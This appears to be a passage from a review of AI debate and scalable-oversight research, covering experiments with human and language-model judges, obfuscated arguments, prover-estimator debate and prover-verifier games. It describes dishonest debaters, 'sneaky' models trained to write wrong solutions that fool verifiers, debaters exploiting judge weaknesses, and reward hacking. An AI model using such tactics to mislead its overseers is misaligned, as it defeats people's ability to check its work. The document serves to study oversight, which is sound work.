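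Debate with human judges depends on the assumption that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this holds. They worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. They also doubted that people could judge a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, even after the dispute had narrowed to one inference, because that inference might contain terms the judge had never seen.

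### Judges who could not see the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear benefit from debate. The debaters were people, including 12 students from New York University's debate team, who stood in for future AI systems. They argued about hard comprehension questions on science fiction stories. The judges couldn't read the stories and saw only the arguments and short quotations, which software marked as genuine. For comparison, other sessions used "consultancy", in which the judge questioned a single expert who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

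Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, though the debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get a dishonest expert to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted. Two earlier studies by Parrish and colleagues found no significant benefit from debate, but their debates stopped after one or two turns and their judges could skim the text for 90 seconds.

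When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared, with 78% correct after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at finding useful quotations and also bad at lying. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results on the same kind of question with a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. It drafted each argument 16 times and submitted the most persuasive version. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements:

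| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

People who could read the stories had scored 89% on a similar set of questions, so debate nearly made up for the judges being unable to read them. Language-model judges gave more accurate verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when the consultants were. Letting people question the debaters between rounds made no difference, which counts against the expectation that people benefit from joining in the argument.

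The certified quotations probably mattered a great deal. Khan and colleagues point out that without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge couldn't tell. The software had already done part of the first of the four checks, whether the premises are true, before the judge began, but most real disputes have no such tool.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, science and logic, with language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, though giving the judge the article worked better still. On the other tasks, debate did little or no better than the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is easy to beat, because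 the consultant is wrong half the time.

### Judges with opinions of their own

People often have strong views about the questions they most need to check, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story, who start with no opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. The participants judged claims about the disease before and after reading arguments by GPT-4o, which had access to relevant sources.

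In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with 507 people and no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant judged only one dispute, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

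| Study and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate and a weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Together these studies show that debate can help people who already have opinions, and that it can help when no text is hidden from the judges. But the gains are smaller than the reading experiments suggested. Participants in the later study began below the 50% they would have got by guessing, so a debate that confused them into guessing would also have raised their scores. Their final score of 57.6% isn't far above chance. The group vote, which gave confident judges more weight, is more encouraging. Discussing the debate with other judges for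 a few minutes produced no further gain.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate mainly protected people from being talked out of correct answers. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. For sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was 4.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Replacing the human judges with AI would make debate much cheaper, but experiments with AI judges have had inconsistent results. Rahman and colleagues found that language models imitating particular kinds of people judged more accurately than people did, reaching 78.5%. Carro and colleagues tested models without assigned beliefs and found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

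Most of these experiments used debate to check answers, whereas Irving and colleagues wanted to use it to train systems. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 studies that did this. In one, by Wells and others, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, by Kenton and others, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its developers wanted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

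### Arguments too long to fault

In the borrower's dispute, the honest system could identify which sentence to quote. By contrast, when Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it, according to the summary in BlueDot Narrated's audio version of their post, *Debate update*.

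A false argument might have 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. If neither debater knows which one, the honest debater can only pick a step at random, and will miss the error 999 times out of 1,000. It could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge can't tell the false argument from the correct one.

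*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that writing out every step in a form people can check doesn't solve this, because the result can be far too long to produce. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscation to be a significant problem in their experiment, but their debaters could settle most questions with a few quotations.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the opponent's role. One system, the prover, splits its case into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each claim a probability of being true, not find the flaw. The prover must then choose a claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

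In the example, the estimator could give every step a probability of 0.999. The prover doesn't know where the error is either, so it can't show that any of these numbers is unreasonable. But if the steps were independent, the chance that all 1,000 were right would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which is too low to accept the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. But some correct arguments lose too. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. A correct proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps would seem to fail this test, because tiny changes in the probabilities of its steps could change the conclusion. A programmer defending a piece of code could do better by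 supplying many overlapping tests, so that no single one matters much.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The theorem also assumes that people judge the final small claims reliably. Lean's kernel avoids this problem for formal proofs by checking every step, but most arguments about contracts or medicine can't be written as formal proofs.

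### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check in the first place. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school mathematics problems. They found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions hard for people to follow, so they added a smaller model, the verifier, and trained the two in alternating rounds:

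1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The larger model writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for solutions that are wrong but still convince the verifier.

The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds of training. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training used only the small model's judgments. This suggests that what is easy for a small model to check is often easy for a person too. But people got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, because the training also taught the model to hide its mistakes.

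The helpful model solved more problems than it had before training, but fewer than a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Accepting the loss may be sensible when a person has to approve each answer, since a correct solution that nobody can check is hard to tell from a plausible mistake. The method also needs problems with known answers, which are scarce in the areas where people most need help. A readable solution, like a chain of thought, may not show how the model reached its answer, so this training does not help with the fourth check.

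### Opponents or partners

In debate, the AI systems argue against each other, while in the inquiry dialogues that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues favour, the parties look for the answer together. Michael and colleagues similarly compare courts where lawyers for each side compete with courts where a neutral magistrate investigates. Critics of the competitive system object that the more skilful lawyer may win. AI debate can reduce this problem by using the same model on both sides. An AI magistrate, however, would have to be truthful, and making AI systems truthful is the problem debate is supposed to solve.

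A person can also question a single system without trusting it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) have the person carry out small checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim, and accept the claim only after enough of them succeed. One of their examples is multiplying two large tables of numbers. A person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of 0s and 1s and compare the results, instead of redoing the whole calculation. A wrong answer fails this check at least half the time, so it has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five checks.

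Adding checks can make errors more likely, because people make mistakes. If a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim gets through five checks without an error about 90% of the time, but through 30 checks only about 55% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with language models in both roles. They cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each person judged one step of an argument. The judgements varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable, so splitting an argument into small pieces doesn't guarantee that people will judge them well.

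The debate experiments don't show that people judge better with AI opponents than with an AI partner. In all four studies with human judges described here, the consultant had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned. That is a fair test of a system that may be dishonest, but it provides little evidence about one that is trying to help and sometimes gets things wrong.

Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing this by letting the consultant choose its own answer. It chose correctly in 71% to 88% of cases, depending on the type of task. The judges did slightly better with the consultant than with a debate when the consultant was right, but much worse when it was wrong, because nobody pointed out the mistake. The judges were language models, so the experiment needs repeating with people. If people behave the same way, an opponent would be most useful on questions that the consultant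 often gets wrong, and might distract them on the rest.
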